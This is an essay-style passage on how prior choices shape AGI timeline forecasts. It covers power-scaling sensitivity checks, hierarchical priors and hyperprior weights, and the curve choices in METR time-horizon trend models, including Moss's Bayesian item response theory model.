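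A dataset of 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes is an example of weak data. Six measurements separated the two groups perfectly, so larger coefficients always fitted at least as well and only the prior limited their size. All six coefficients had prior scores above 0.05, and four had likelihood scores below 0.05. Changing the prior would not have removed the sensitivity, because the data cannot determine how large the coefficients should be.

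The simplest case of this problem is a record with only one outcome. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a researcher who expects an event about once in a thousand observations and then sees none in 100. With a Beta(1, 999) prior, the calculation used for AGI gives scores of 0.38 for the prior and 0.04 for the likelihood. The prior has the weight of 999 earlier failures, so another 100 don't change the estimate much.

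The record of AI research is similar, but its likelihood score of 0.07 is just above the threshold. Applying the threshold mechanically would therefore wrongly diagnose a conflict between the prior and the data, even though the 1/300 prior gave the 64 failures a probability of 82% and strengthening either the prior or the likelihood lowers the forecast. The large gap between the prior and likelihood scores correctly indicates that the data are weak relative to the prior.

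### Scaling evidence about current systems

The diagnosis could change if the forecaster adds evidence about what AI systems can do. In the earlier illustration, the forecast at the start of 2027 is 2.6%, and everything known about current systems is twenty times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as it is if AGI does not. Combining the forecast with this evidence raises it to 35%.

Doubling the power of the prior over p lowers this forecast to 23%, and halving it raises the forecast to 48%. Doubling the power of the new evidence squares the factor of twenty and raises the forecast to 92%, while halving it takes the square root and lowers the forecast to 11%. The prior now lowers the forecast while the evidence raises it, and the evidence has the larger effect.

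When scaling the likelihood, powers below 1 are probably more relevant here than powers above 1. A forecaster who treats ten benchmark results as independent when they mostly measure the same ability counts some of the evidence more than once. Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 is a crude correction for this. Kallioinen and colleagues also suggest scaling different sources of data separately, which can show whether they imply different values for a shared parameter.

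### What the check misses

Raising a flat prior to any power leaves it flat, so Laplace's uniform prior has a prior score of exactly zero. The likelihood score is 0.40, so by this check the data dominate. Yet this prior was far too optimistic in 1956, and its forecast for 2036 is very sensitive to contamination. The check compares the prior only with stronger and weaker versions of itself, so it can't show that the prior was a bad choice.

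Power-scaling also cannot move a prior's peak. A normal prior centred on zero stays centred there, and Davidson's priors still peak at a yearly chance of zero. The check therefore can't address Hanson's objection that the distribution should peak in the future. Kallioinen and colleagues mention shifting the mean as a possible extension.

The result can even depend on whether the analyst writes the prior in terms of the yearly chance of AGI, p, or its logarithm. Switching to the logarithm multiplies the AGI prior's density by p, and raising that density to the power α gives Beta(α, 298α + 1) for the yearly chance itself. Doubling the power then raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.7%, and halving it lowers the forecast to 3.5%. The forecast looks fairly robust in this version only because the power changes the number of virtual successes, a less important input, and leaves the first-trial probability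 almost fixed at 1/300.

A low score for one quantity does not guarantee that every reasonable prior would give a similar answer. Kallioinen and colleagues tried several priors in a study of 50 children with ear infections. One was a deliberately unreasonable prior for a parameter that controls how much the children differ. Under that prior, the check flagged the parameter but not the treatment effects, even though the estimated effects differed from those under the other priors. In hierarchical models like the one used here, the analyst should scale only the top-level prior.

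A high score is not always a problem either. Widening one prior in a model of head acceleration during a simulated motorcycle crash removed the sensitivity from the predictions but not from the parameters. Kallioinen and colleagues advise analysts of complex models to check the sensitivity of the quantities they care about. They did this with a model of COVID-19 deaths in 14 countries, scaling three priors one at a time. The predictions for days 30 to 70 were sensitive to the prior on how much the virus's baseline rate of spread varied between countries. For Germany on day 50, strengthening the prior and strengthening the data moved the prediction in opposite directions, which suggested that the prior and the data conflicted.

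Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting priors until the warnings stop, and note that changing the body-fat priors might not have been appropriate if those priors had come from real knowledge of the subject. In the AGI example, the prior score drops below 0.05 only when the first-trial probability reaches about 1/10, which implies an even chance of AGI by 1965. Someone who kept adjusting the 1/300 prior until its score fell below 0.05 would raise the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 18% without learning anything new about AI.

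## Hierarchical priors and whether they settle the matter

A forecaster can treat the first-trial probability as another unknown and give it a probability distribution, rather than defend a single value. A distribution over the parameters of a prior, or over several candidate priors, is called a hyperprior. The forecaster then hopes to learn the right prior from the evidence.

Whether a hierarchical prior can settle the matter depends on which evidence the forecaster has. A hyperprior may just average a few candidate priors for a single case, such as AGI, and adjust the average using that case's own record. A hierarchical model goes further by giving many related cases a shared prior and using all their outcomes to estimate it. The mathematics is the same, but only the hierarchical model brings in new data.

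### Averaging three candidates

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to three priors, with first-trial probabilities of 1/100, 1/300 and 1/1000. Under a prior with a first-trial probability of 1/N, the probability of 64 failures in a row is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + 64). To update on those failures by Bayes' theorem, the forecaster multiplies each prior's weight by this probability and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

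| First-trial probability | Weight in 1956 | Probability of 64 failures | Weight at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 26% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 33% | 82% | 35% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 33% | 94% | 40% | 1.5% |

Averaging the three forecasts with the new weights gives 4.3%. With the original weights it would have been 4.9%.

Updating the weights helps much more when one of the candidates is bad. If Laplace's rule is added with the same starting weight as the others, the average with fixed weights is 8.6%. But Laplace's rule gave the 64 failures a probability of only 1/65, so updating cuts its odds against the other three by a factor of about 50, from 1:3 to 1:154. The forecast drops to 4.4%, close to what it would be without Laplace's rule.

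The remaining disagreement, between 1/100 and 1/1000, is the one that matters, and here the record does very little. It favours 1/1000 by only 1.5 to 1. Reaching 3 to 1 would take about 280 years without AGI, and no run of failures, however long, could favour it by more than 10.1 to 1. (By that stage the two priors would give nearly the same forecast anyway.)

The forecast still depends on the starting weights. Someone who began with 60% on 1/100, 30% on 1/300 and 10% on 1/1000 now forecasts 6.3%, while someone who began with the 60% and 10% swapped forecasts 2.8%.

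A weighted average of priors is itself a prior. The equal mixture has a first-trial probability of 1/209 and updates on 64 failures about as strongly as a single beta prior with half a virtual success. The forecaster has replaced a choice of N with a choice of weights, which may be easier to make sensibly but still needs a justification.

### Davidson's weights

Davidson got his low, central and high estimates from a hyperprior of this kind, with the weights below.

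| Input | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar years) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% later | 20% on 1956, 80% later |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
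| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson set the weights by intuition. The first-trial probability also differs from column to column, so the hyperprior does not average over the most important input. He varied that input outside the hyperprior, which is why he got three estimates.

At first he thought that updating the weights was optional, but he changed his mind after working through an example with a button. Alex thinks it equally likely that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and that the button never makes one. If Alex never changes these weights, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so three silent presses have a probability of 0.75³, or 42%. But Alex also thinks there is a 50% chance that the button is silent forever, and three silent presses can't be less likely than that. The same contradiction appears in any timeline forecast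 that averages several models with fixed weights and then recalculates each year.

In the low estimate, updating barely changes the weights. Under the two versions that allow AGI, the failures up to 2020 had probabilities of 94% and 90%, so the weights of 50%, 30% and 20% become roughly 50%, 29% and 21%. Davidson writes that the hyperprior "does almost none of the work here".

Reweighting the candidate priors changes the forecast more when one of them was confident of early success. Davidson paired the 1/300 calendar-year version with an optimistic version based on computation, giving each half the weight. The computation version's share fell to 23%, which cut the combined forecast from 13% to 8.3%. He also tried a version that starts counting only once a single AI system has used more computation than it takes to run a human brain for two weeks. Developers passed that point recently, so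 few failures counted against this version. Its share rose to 55%, and the combined forecast rose from 13% to 14%. A late start date can therefore protect an optimistic prior from the update, so it needs a separate justification.

If some of the initial weight goes to the possibility that AGI is impossible, a higher first-trial probability can lower the forecast. With 20% of the weight on impossibility and the rest on a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises to 23% and the forecast is 3.2%. With the rest on 1/10, it rises to 67%, because 64 failures would be surprising if AGI were that easy. The forecast is then 5.9%, lower than the 7.9% from 1/50. Davidson finds such large jumps implausible and takes them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20. This again rules out only priors that few people would defend.

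### Learning the prior from other cases

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) gives a standard example of a hierarchical model. Eight schools tested coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and each got a noisy estimate of how many points the coaching added. The model assumes that the schools' true effects come from one normal distribution, and it estimates the average and standard deviation of that distribution from all the schools together.

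Each school's estimate then moves towards the group average, which statisticians call partial pooling. If s is the standard error of a school's own estimate and σ is the standard deviation of the true effects between schools, the estimate moves this fraction of the way:

**s² / (s² + σ²)**

Suppose one school measures a gain of 30 points with a standard error of 15, and the group average is 10. If σ, the standard deviation of true gains across schools, is 5, the school's estimate falls to 12 points. If σ is 15 it falls to 20, and if σ is 30 it falls to 26. A noisy estimate moves closer to the group average when the group varies less.

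Analysts can justify sharing a prior across cases if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the analyst's beliefs before seeing the results. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) explains that a weaker form, partial exchangeability, leads to hierarchical models for combining related experiments. With enough related cases, the analyst can estimate the shared prior from the data. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) finds that in many models with a very large number of parameters, learning from many related tasks together eventually becomes much more efficient than treating each task separately. Some models of AI ability and task difficulty also share information in this way.

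For AGI, the related cases would be other ambitious technologies that a research field set out to build. Suppose each has its own yearly chance of success, drawn from a shared prior whose first-trial probability is unknown but is either 1/100, 1/300 or 1/1000. The chance that a technology arrives within a century of work is then 50%, 25% or 9%. Now suppose, as an illustration, that researchers pursued twenty such technologies for a century each and completed five.

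The probability of five successes in twenty is proportional to q⁵(1 − q)¹⁵, where q is the chance for each technology. Five successes are 14 times as probable under 1/300 as under 1/100, and 9 times as probable under 1/300 as under 1/1000. If the forecaster starts with equal weights and also includes the 64 years without AGI, the weights become 4% on 1/100, 85% on 1/300 and 11% on 1/1000.

The table compares three people's forecasts. The sceptic starts with 10%, 30% and 60% on the three candidates, in the same order, and the optimist starts with 60%, 30% and 10%.

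| Evidence | Sceptic | Equal weights | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 years without AGI | 2.8% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| The same, plus one success among four other technologies | 2.9% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| The same, plus five successes among twenty | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.5% |

Data on twenty technologies nearly eliminate the disagreement, although the central forecast hardly changes. Most of the disagreement remains if the data cover only four technologies with the same success rate.

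Nobody seems to have assembled a dataset that could play this role. Davidson's list of eleven successes leaves out the failures. He would have liked to see a list of the central aims of scientific fields, with the share that each field achieved. He also suggests collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and testing his method on them. A list compiled from memory would probably favour successes, and a hierarchical model fitted to it would make AGI look too easy and give a misleadingly narrow range.

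### Whether AGI belongs in the group

The gain also depends on AGI being exchangeable with the other technologies. One reason to doubt this is Davidson's view that AGI is especially likely to require several independent achievements, which is partly why he chose a first-trial probability as low as 1/300. One could also argue that AGI would be easier to achieve because it has attracted far more money and talent than most of the technologies on any such list.

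If the sceptic and the optimist each give only a 50% chance that AGI belongs with the twenty technologies, and otherwise go back to their original weights, their forecasts become 3.2% and 5.4%. The gap between them is now 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 before they looked at other technologies and 0.8 when they fully trusted the comparison. More technologies would not close the gap, because they would provide no evidence about whether AGI resembles them.

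*On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2025) compares a model that estimates the average of a group with one that fixes this average at zero. Estimating it gives smaller errors on average unless the true effects are nearly independent of one another, and this exception narrows as the number of groups grows. That is a good argument for hierarchies in clinical trials at many hospitals, which plainly have something in common. It doesn't help with a single unusual case, because the paper's measure of error is a sum over all the groups, and a method can do well on the total while doing badly on one group.

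### How much the cases differ

The strength of partial pooling depends on σ. A handful of groups provides little information about σ, so the prior on σ can determine that strength.

Gelman shows this with the eight schools example. With a uniform prior on σ, most of the posterior probability lies below 20 points, with a small tail above. A common alternative was an inverse-gamma prior on σ², which is convenient for computation. With both parameters set to 1, this prior concentrates σ between about 0.5 and 5. The likelihood is nearly flat in that range, so the posterior nearly reproduces the prior, and the model pools the schools much more strongly than under the uniform prior.

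Many analysts instead set both parameters to 0.001 to make the prior uninformative, but this gives it an even sharper peak near zero. Data from a hierarchical model can never rule out σ = 0, so a prior that concentrates probability near zero pulls the posterior toward zero. Making the parameters still smaller doesn't help, because the posterior doesn't converge to a limit.

The uniform prior fails when there are very few groups. When Gelman repeated the analysis with only three of the schools, the posterior for σ had an implausibly long upper tail, which leads to too little pooling. With one or two groups, the uniform prior gives no valid posterior, which in effect means treating σ as infinite. For fewer than about five groups, he recommends a half-t prior, such as the half-Cauchy, whose density is proportional to 1/(σ² + A²). This density is fairly flat below A and falls off gently above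 it. For the three schools he set A to 25 points, a little higher than he expected σ to be, and this removed most of the unrealistic tail.

Polson and Scott, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often.

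The calculation for the twenty technologies avoided this problem only by assuming one virtual success, which fixes how much their yearly chances of arriving differ. Suppose instead that the average technology has a 25% chance of arriving within a century, but nobody knows how much the yearly chances differ. If all the technologies have the same yearly chance, the probability of AGI by 2036 after 64 failures is 4.5%. With one virtual success, it is 4.2%. With 0.1 virtual successes, meaning a few technologies are easy and most are extremely hard, it is 2.0%.

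The dates on which technologies arrived could distinguish these possibilities, since a mixture of easy and very hard technologies would produce many early arrivals followed by a long gap. Knowing only which technologies arrived within a century is not enough, however long the list, because every possibility gives each technology the same 25% chance of arriving in that time.

### Why another level does not end the argument

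A forecaster who is unsure about A, or about the starting weights, can put a prior on those too. Gelman did this for an agricultural-style experiment with nine sources of variation, giving their standard deviations a shared half-Cauchy prior and estimating its scale, A, from the data. The estimate of A was 1.8 (95% interval 0.5 to 5.1), and the estimates of the individual standard deviations became much more precise. The extra level worked because there were nine standard deviations from which to estimate A.

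Data generally contain less information about each higher level of a hierarchy, a result associated with a 1981 paper by Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot. The data depend on a hyperparameter only through the parameters below it, so they cannot contain more information about the hyperparameter than about those parameters.

In the three-candidate example, the 64 years without AGI move the distribution over its yearly chance by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.050, but they move the weights on the three candidates by only 0.016. They would move a third level, with a prior over the sceptic's weights and the optimist's weights, even less. Such weak evidence about which weights to use is a problem because the optimist's forecast is more than twice the sceptic's.

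Extra levels can also cause problems. Berger, Strawderman and Tang (2005) point out that analysts often choose priors for hyperparameters casually, and that the effects of these choices can multiply as the number of hyperparameters grows. In extreme cases the posterior is no longer a valid probability distribution. The Stan developers' *Hierarchical priors* advises analysts to use as much real information for a hyperprior as for any other prior, since a hyperprior often governs only a handful of parameters. Ghosh and colleagues favour deeper hierarchies in most applications, but accept that each added layer can bring hyperparameters that the data barely determine.

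### Checking a hierarchy

Roos and colleagues designed their sensitivity check for hierarchical models, where they consider it impractical to find the full range of answers over a class of priors. They change the parameters of one prior in every direction, keeping the Hellinger distance from the original prior fixed, and look for the direction that moves the posterior furthest. A high ratio of posterior movement to prior change can mean that the prior is misplaced or that its level of the hierarchy has too little data.

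The same ratio can be calculated for the weights on the three first-trial probabilities. After 64 years without AGI, it is 1.03 for a change from equal weights to the optimist's and 0.93 for a change to the sceptic's, so the hyperpriors are essentially no closer together after those years. Both ratios fall to about 0.5 when the twenty other technologies are included.

Whether a hierarchical model appears sensitive to its prior can also depend on how the analyst writes the model. Sugasawa used data on tumours in 71 groups of rats. Each group has its own tumour rate, and the rates share a beta prior with parameters α and β. He first put gamma priors on α and β directly, then put them instead on two other quantities, one that sets the average rate and one, γ = 1/√(α + β), that sets how much the groups differ. In each version he started with both parameters of the gamma prior set to 1 and tried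 alternatives with both as high as 10. The posterior was sensitive to the change in the first version but not in the second.

Sugasawa's explanation is that the data provide little direct information about α and β. The two versions also test very different changes. A gamma prior with both parameters equal to 10 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Suppose the groups are similar enough that α + β is 16, which makes γ equal to 0.25. This is 2.4 standard deviations from the prior mean in the second version, but 31 in the first. An analyst who ran only the second version could conclude that the prior hardly matters because the test was much milder.

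Forecasts of AGI have the same ambiguity. Suppose a forecaster allows every first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100 and wants to treat them all evenly. Three different hyperpriors could each pass for the neutral choice. One that is flat in N gives a 3.0% chance of AGI by 2036, one that is flat in the logarithm of N gives 4.2%, and one that is flat in the first-trial probability itself gives 5.6%.

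Power-scaling should apply only to the top level of a hierarchy because, as Kallioinen and colleagues explain, scaling the middle level as well affects the parameters twice, possibly in opposite directions. In the three-candidate example, the top level is the set of weights and the middle level is each candidate's beta prior. Squaring both levels multiplies each candidate's weight by a factor roughly proportional to N, since a narrower prior has a taller peak. Equal weights become 7%, 21% and 71% before any data, and the forecast after 64 failures falls from 4.3% to 1.4%. Much of that drop comes from how the calculation treats tall, narrow priors, but an analyst could mistake it for a finding about the forecast.

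Scaling only the top level avoids that error but can miss the sensitivity entirely. Equal weights, like any flat prior, score zero. For the optimist's weights, doubling the power raises the forecast from 6.3% to 7.5%, and halving it lowers the forecast to 5.4%. Neither forecast is close to the sceptic's 2.8%, because raising the weights to a power can exaggerate or flatten the optimist's preferences but not reverse them.

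## Forecasts fitted to capability trends

The forecaster in Davidson's model knows only that nobody has built AGI yet. A forecast fitted to capability trends uses far more data, because researchers can fit a curve to AI systems' results on hundreds of timed tasks. With this much data, the prior has little influence on the estimated growth rate along a given curve. It still influences which shape of curve the forecaster favors, and the shape has a larger effect on distant dates.

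### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), with a success rate of 50% as the standard. In early 2026 the test suite had about 230 tasks, which would take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Each system usually attempted each task eight times. In a March 2026 note on its assumptions, METR gives the formula it fits to the results:

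**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))**

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the h and β that make each system's results most probable. The 80% time horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours, and a slope of 0.6 would give an 80% time horizon of 71 minutes.

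METR then plots ln h against release date and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth in h. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months.

Neither step has an explicit prior, but a straight line gives zero probability to growth that speeds up or slows down.

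### Moss's hierarchical model

Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, combined METR's two steps in one Bayesian model. He used item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions. For system i and task j, the model has this form:

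- success: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))
- difficulty: bⱼ = c + k ln tⱼ + vⱼ
- ability: θᵢ = f(xᵢ) + uᵢ

A system's ability is θ, a task's difficulty is b, and the parameter a measures how sharply a task separates strong systems from weak ones. The trend f depends on the release date x. The term u allows systems released on the same day to differ in ability, and v allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Both terms come from normal distributions whose spread the model estimates, which makes the model hierarchical. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. One that is a standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI systems as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

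A system has a 50% chance on a task of average difficulty when its ability equals that difficulty, so ln h = (θ − c)/k. A straight line for ability therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon, and a line that bends upwards means faster than exponential growth. Moss tried four curves:

- linear, f(x) = g₀ + g₁x;
- quadratic, f(x) = g₀ + g₁x + g₂x²;
- a power law, whose exponent lets growth speed up or slow down;
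- a saturating curve, which levels off.

All four curves fitted the results about equally well. Moss scored each curve by the logarithm of the probability it gave to results left out of the fit, and the total scores differed by at most about 6 points. The table shows when the 50% time horizon reaches one month and 125 years under each curve.

| Curve | One month: mean | 95% interval | 125 years: mean | 95% interval |
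|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, a singularity. The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior. The likelihood is noninformative about the date, so a singularity forecast based on this curve would largely reproduce the forecaster's prior.

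### Mixing two curves

A forecaster who is unsure which curve is right can give each one a weight, as the earlier hyperprior did for first-trial probabilities. Suppose the forecaster wants to know whether the 125-year horizon will arrive before 2031. If each published interval is treated as the middle 95% of a normal distribution, the standard deviation is 28/3.92 = 7.1 months for the linear curve and 44/3.92 = 11.2 months for the quadratic curve.

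The start of 2031 is 18.5 months (2.6 standard deviations) before the linear curve's mean date, so the probability that the date falls before 2031 is 0.5% under that curve. It is 12.5 months (1.1 standard deviations) after the quadratic curve's mean date, which gives a probability of 87%. If the quadratic curve has weight w, the combined forecast is 0.5% × (1 − w) + 87% × w.

| Weight on the quadratic curve | 125-year horizon before 2031 |
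|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 75% | 65% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 100% | 87% |

Forecasters who start with very different weights still disagree widely after seeing moderate evidence. If an observation is three times as probable under the quadratic curve as under the linear one, someone who starts with a 10% weight on the quadratic raises their forecast from 9% to 22%, while someone who starts with a 90% weight raises theirs from 78% to 84%.

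Giving the saturating curve 20% of the weight and the other two curves 40% each lowers the probability further, to 35%. A mean date is then no longer a useful summary, because part of the distribution never reaches the threshold.

### Does the prior on the parameters matter?

AI coding tools chose all of Moss's priors, and he thought they looked reasonable. He says he didn't test how sensitive his results were to the priors, but with so much data he doesn't expect the choice of priors to matter much.

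For the linear curve's growth rate, a rough calculation supports him. His doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, corresponds to 2.79 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.23. Treat that as the contribution of the data, and combine it with a sceptical prior centred on METR's original seven months, or 1.71 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 1. Each source counts in proportion to one over its variance, so the data get a weight of 19.4 and the prior a weight of 1:

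(19.4 × 2.79 + 1 × 1.71) / 20.4 = 2.74 doublings a year

The doubling time rises only to 4.4 months. If the line stays fixed at the average release date in Moss's data, September 2024, the 125-year horizon arrives about two months later. A much narrower prior, with a standard deviation of 0.5, delays it by about seven months. Switching to the quadratic curve brings it forward by 31 months.

Korenblit, a data science student, extended Moss's model and added a term for errors in the recorded task lengths. He first gave those errors a prior value of 0.8 on a logarithmic scale. Commenters on Moss's post suggested a value closer to 1.25, but he reports that refitting the model with that value changed little.

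The distinction between parameters and shape is blurry, though, because the linear curve is the quadratic curve with all the prior probability on g₂ = 0. A prior that keeps g₂ close to zero gives dates near 2032, and one that lets g₂ vary widely gives dates near 2030. Varying the prior on g₂ would therefore have shown the sensitivity that Moss found by comparing curves. He was right about the growth rate, and he says of the choice between curves that "your priors rule here".

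### Penalties that act as priors

Many forecasters fit curves without calling themselves Bayesian. They often add a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, which has the same effect as a prior. If a method maximises the log-likelihood minus λβ², its estimate is the peak of the posterior under a normal prior on β with mean zero and variance 1/(2λ).

METR had such a prior by mistake. Until March 2026, it chose each system's h and β to maximise

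**C × (log-likelihood) − β²**, with C = 10

This amounts to a normal prior on the slope with mean zero and variance 1/2, while C raises the likelihood to a power, as in power-scaling. A slope of zero would mean a system does as well on long tasks as on short ones, which nobody believed. The penalty made every fitted curve a little too flat. For a strong system, which succeeds at most tasks in the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated time horizon was too high. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 20%. METR's code still contains the term, but C is now 100,000, so the term has no practical effect (METR, 2026).

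The correction has a small effect on dates. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or 1.4 months at Moss's rate.

The formula assumed for the chance of success can affect the estimate as much as the penalty does. AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR's formula gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the whole fitted curve. As a test, METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This improved Claude Opus 4.6's record, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

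METR also tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead of towards zero. Predictions for task families left out of the fit kept improving as the pull got stronger, and the best version gave every system the same slope, which is called complete pooling in hierarchical modelling.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines several mathematics benchmarks into one index by fitting a model like Moss's, with a penalty of 0.378 on each question's slope (how sharply it separates systems) and 0.0001 on its difficulty. Epoch AI chose these penalties so that 95% of the slopes would lie within a factor of ten of the median. The slope penalty can be read as a normal prior on the logarithm of the slope with a standard deviation of √(1/(2 × 0.378)) = 1.15, so two standard deviations correspond to a factor of ten. By the same formula, the prior on difficulty has a standard deviation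 of about 71, so it is almost flat.

Limits on parameters are a stronger kind of prior. Epoch AI lets its quadratic trend bend upwards but not downwards, so a gradual slowdown has zero probability under that curve.

### Replies from METR's researchers

Thomas Kwa replied to Moss that METR had results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the linear curve and a power law close to it would fit the whole period best. If so, the older data would help to separate the curves. But when Moss refitted his models to all the available results, he found that the scores differed even less, by at most about 3 points. The longer record has a kink that no single smooth curve follows well. Korenblit fitted a line with one bend, in early 2024. The bent line got 64% of the weight when he combined it with a straight line to get the best predictions, which he calls "a lean, not a clear win".

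Whether to include the early systems therefore depends partly on what shape the forecaster thinks the trend has. A forecaster who thinks progress follows one smooth curve should include them, but one who thinks the process changed in 2024 has little reason to.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, was more concerned about the task lengths. When nobody has timed a person completing a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. Barry had heard that, for some of the tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. He also said that only about five of the thirty longest tasks had measured times. Moss treats all the lengths as exact and says this makes his intervals too narrow.

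Random errors in task lengths have little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

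Errors that grow with task length are more misleading because they look like a change in the growth rate. If researchers overestimate how long the longest tasks take people, the newest systems' time horizons will be inflated and a steady trend will seem to bend upwards. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa passed on a colleague's warning that such errors could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

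The third dispute was over 80% time horizons. Moss distinguishes a typical task of a given length from a random one. Some tasks are much harder than average, and they lower the success rate on random tasks by more than the easy ones raise it. Moss put the 80% time horizon at about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, for a model Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss first thought METR was measuring typical tasks. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's method is closer to measuring random tasks, because it includes all tasks of a given length in the same fit, and Moss withdrew that part of his criticism.

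Barry agreed that the random version is the right one, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% time horizons about twice METR's. He thought this was probably because Moss's model treats errors in the estimated lengths as real differences in difficulty. Moss thought priors would largely determine 80% time horizons until someone models the human times properly.

This disagreement matters less for dates. A 22-fold gap, such as 110 minutes versus 5 minutes, is 4.5 doublings, or 19 months if each doubling takes 4.3 months. Moss's linear forecasts for reaching a 125-year horizon at 80% success are 20 months apart, with December 2032 for typical tasks and August 2034 for random ones.

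### Is there a natural scale for the curve?

Moss assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Systems that improve at a steady pace will seem to speed up as they pass through the flat region and slow down afterwards.

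*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement. Without such a scale, one can't say that progress is exponential or that it is slowing. A forecaster can still predict when a system will pass a stated test, but the assumption that ability grows in a straight line isn't a neutral starting point, because it depends on how one measures ability. Hyperpriors that were flat in N or in its logarithm had the same problem.

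### Checking a predicted date

These are the steps of a full check for a forecast such as "the 125-year horizon arrives in July 2032":

1. Fix the threshold, the success rate and the kind of task, so that every version of the model predicts the same thing.
2. List every prior, including penalties, limits on parameters and the shape of the curve.
3. Fit the model, then record the median date, an interval and the probability of crossing before a chosen year.
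4. Strengthen and weaken the prior on each parameter. Reweight the existing draws where the weights are stable, and refit the model where they are not.
5. Refit with other curves, including at least one that slows down, and score each on results later than those used to fit it.
6. Mix the curves under several sets of weights that informed people might hold.
7. Vary the data by dropping early systems, adding errors to task lengths and leaving out tasks that nobody has timed.
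8. Report how far each change moved the date.

Moss's results and the calculations above allow a partial version. Each row changes one thing about the linear forecast of July 2032 at 50% success.

| Change | Effect on the mean date |
|---|---|
| Time horizons 20% lower, as in METR's correction | 1 month later |
| Prior on the growth rate centred on seven-month doublings | 2 to 7 months later |
| Doubling time 10% shorter or longer | 9 months earlier or later |
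| 80% success on a random task | 25 months later |
| Power-law curve | 25 months earlier |
| Quadratic curve | 31 months earlier |
| Saturating curve | Almost never crosses |

The change to 80% success alters the question, but among the changes that don't, the choice of curve has by far the largest effect. Kwa gives a similar example from the AI Futures Model, where the assumed rate at which growth speeds up can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

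### Whether the evidence from 2026 separates the curves

Moss's data end with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The first measurements after that were high but too imprecise to show much. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. But the 95% interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than 15 months of growth at Moss's rate.

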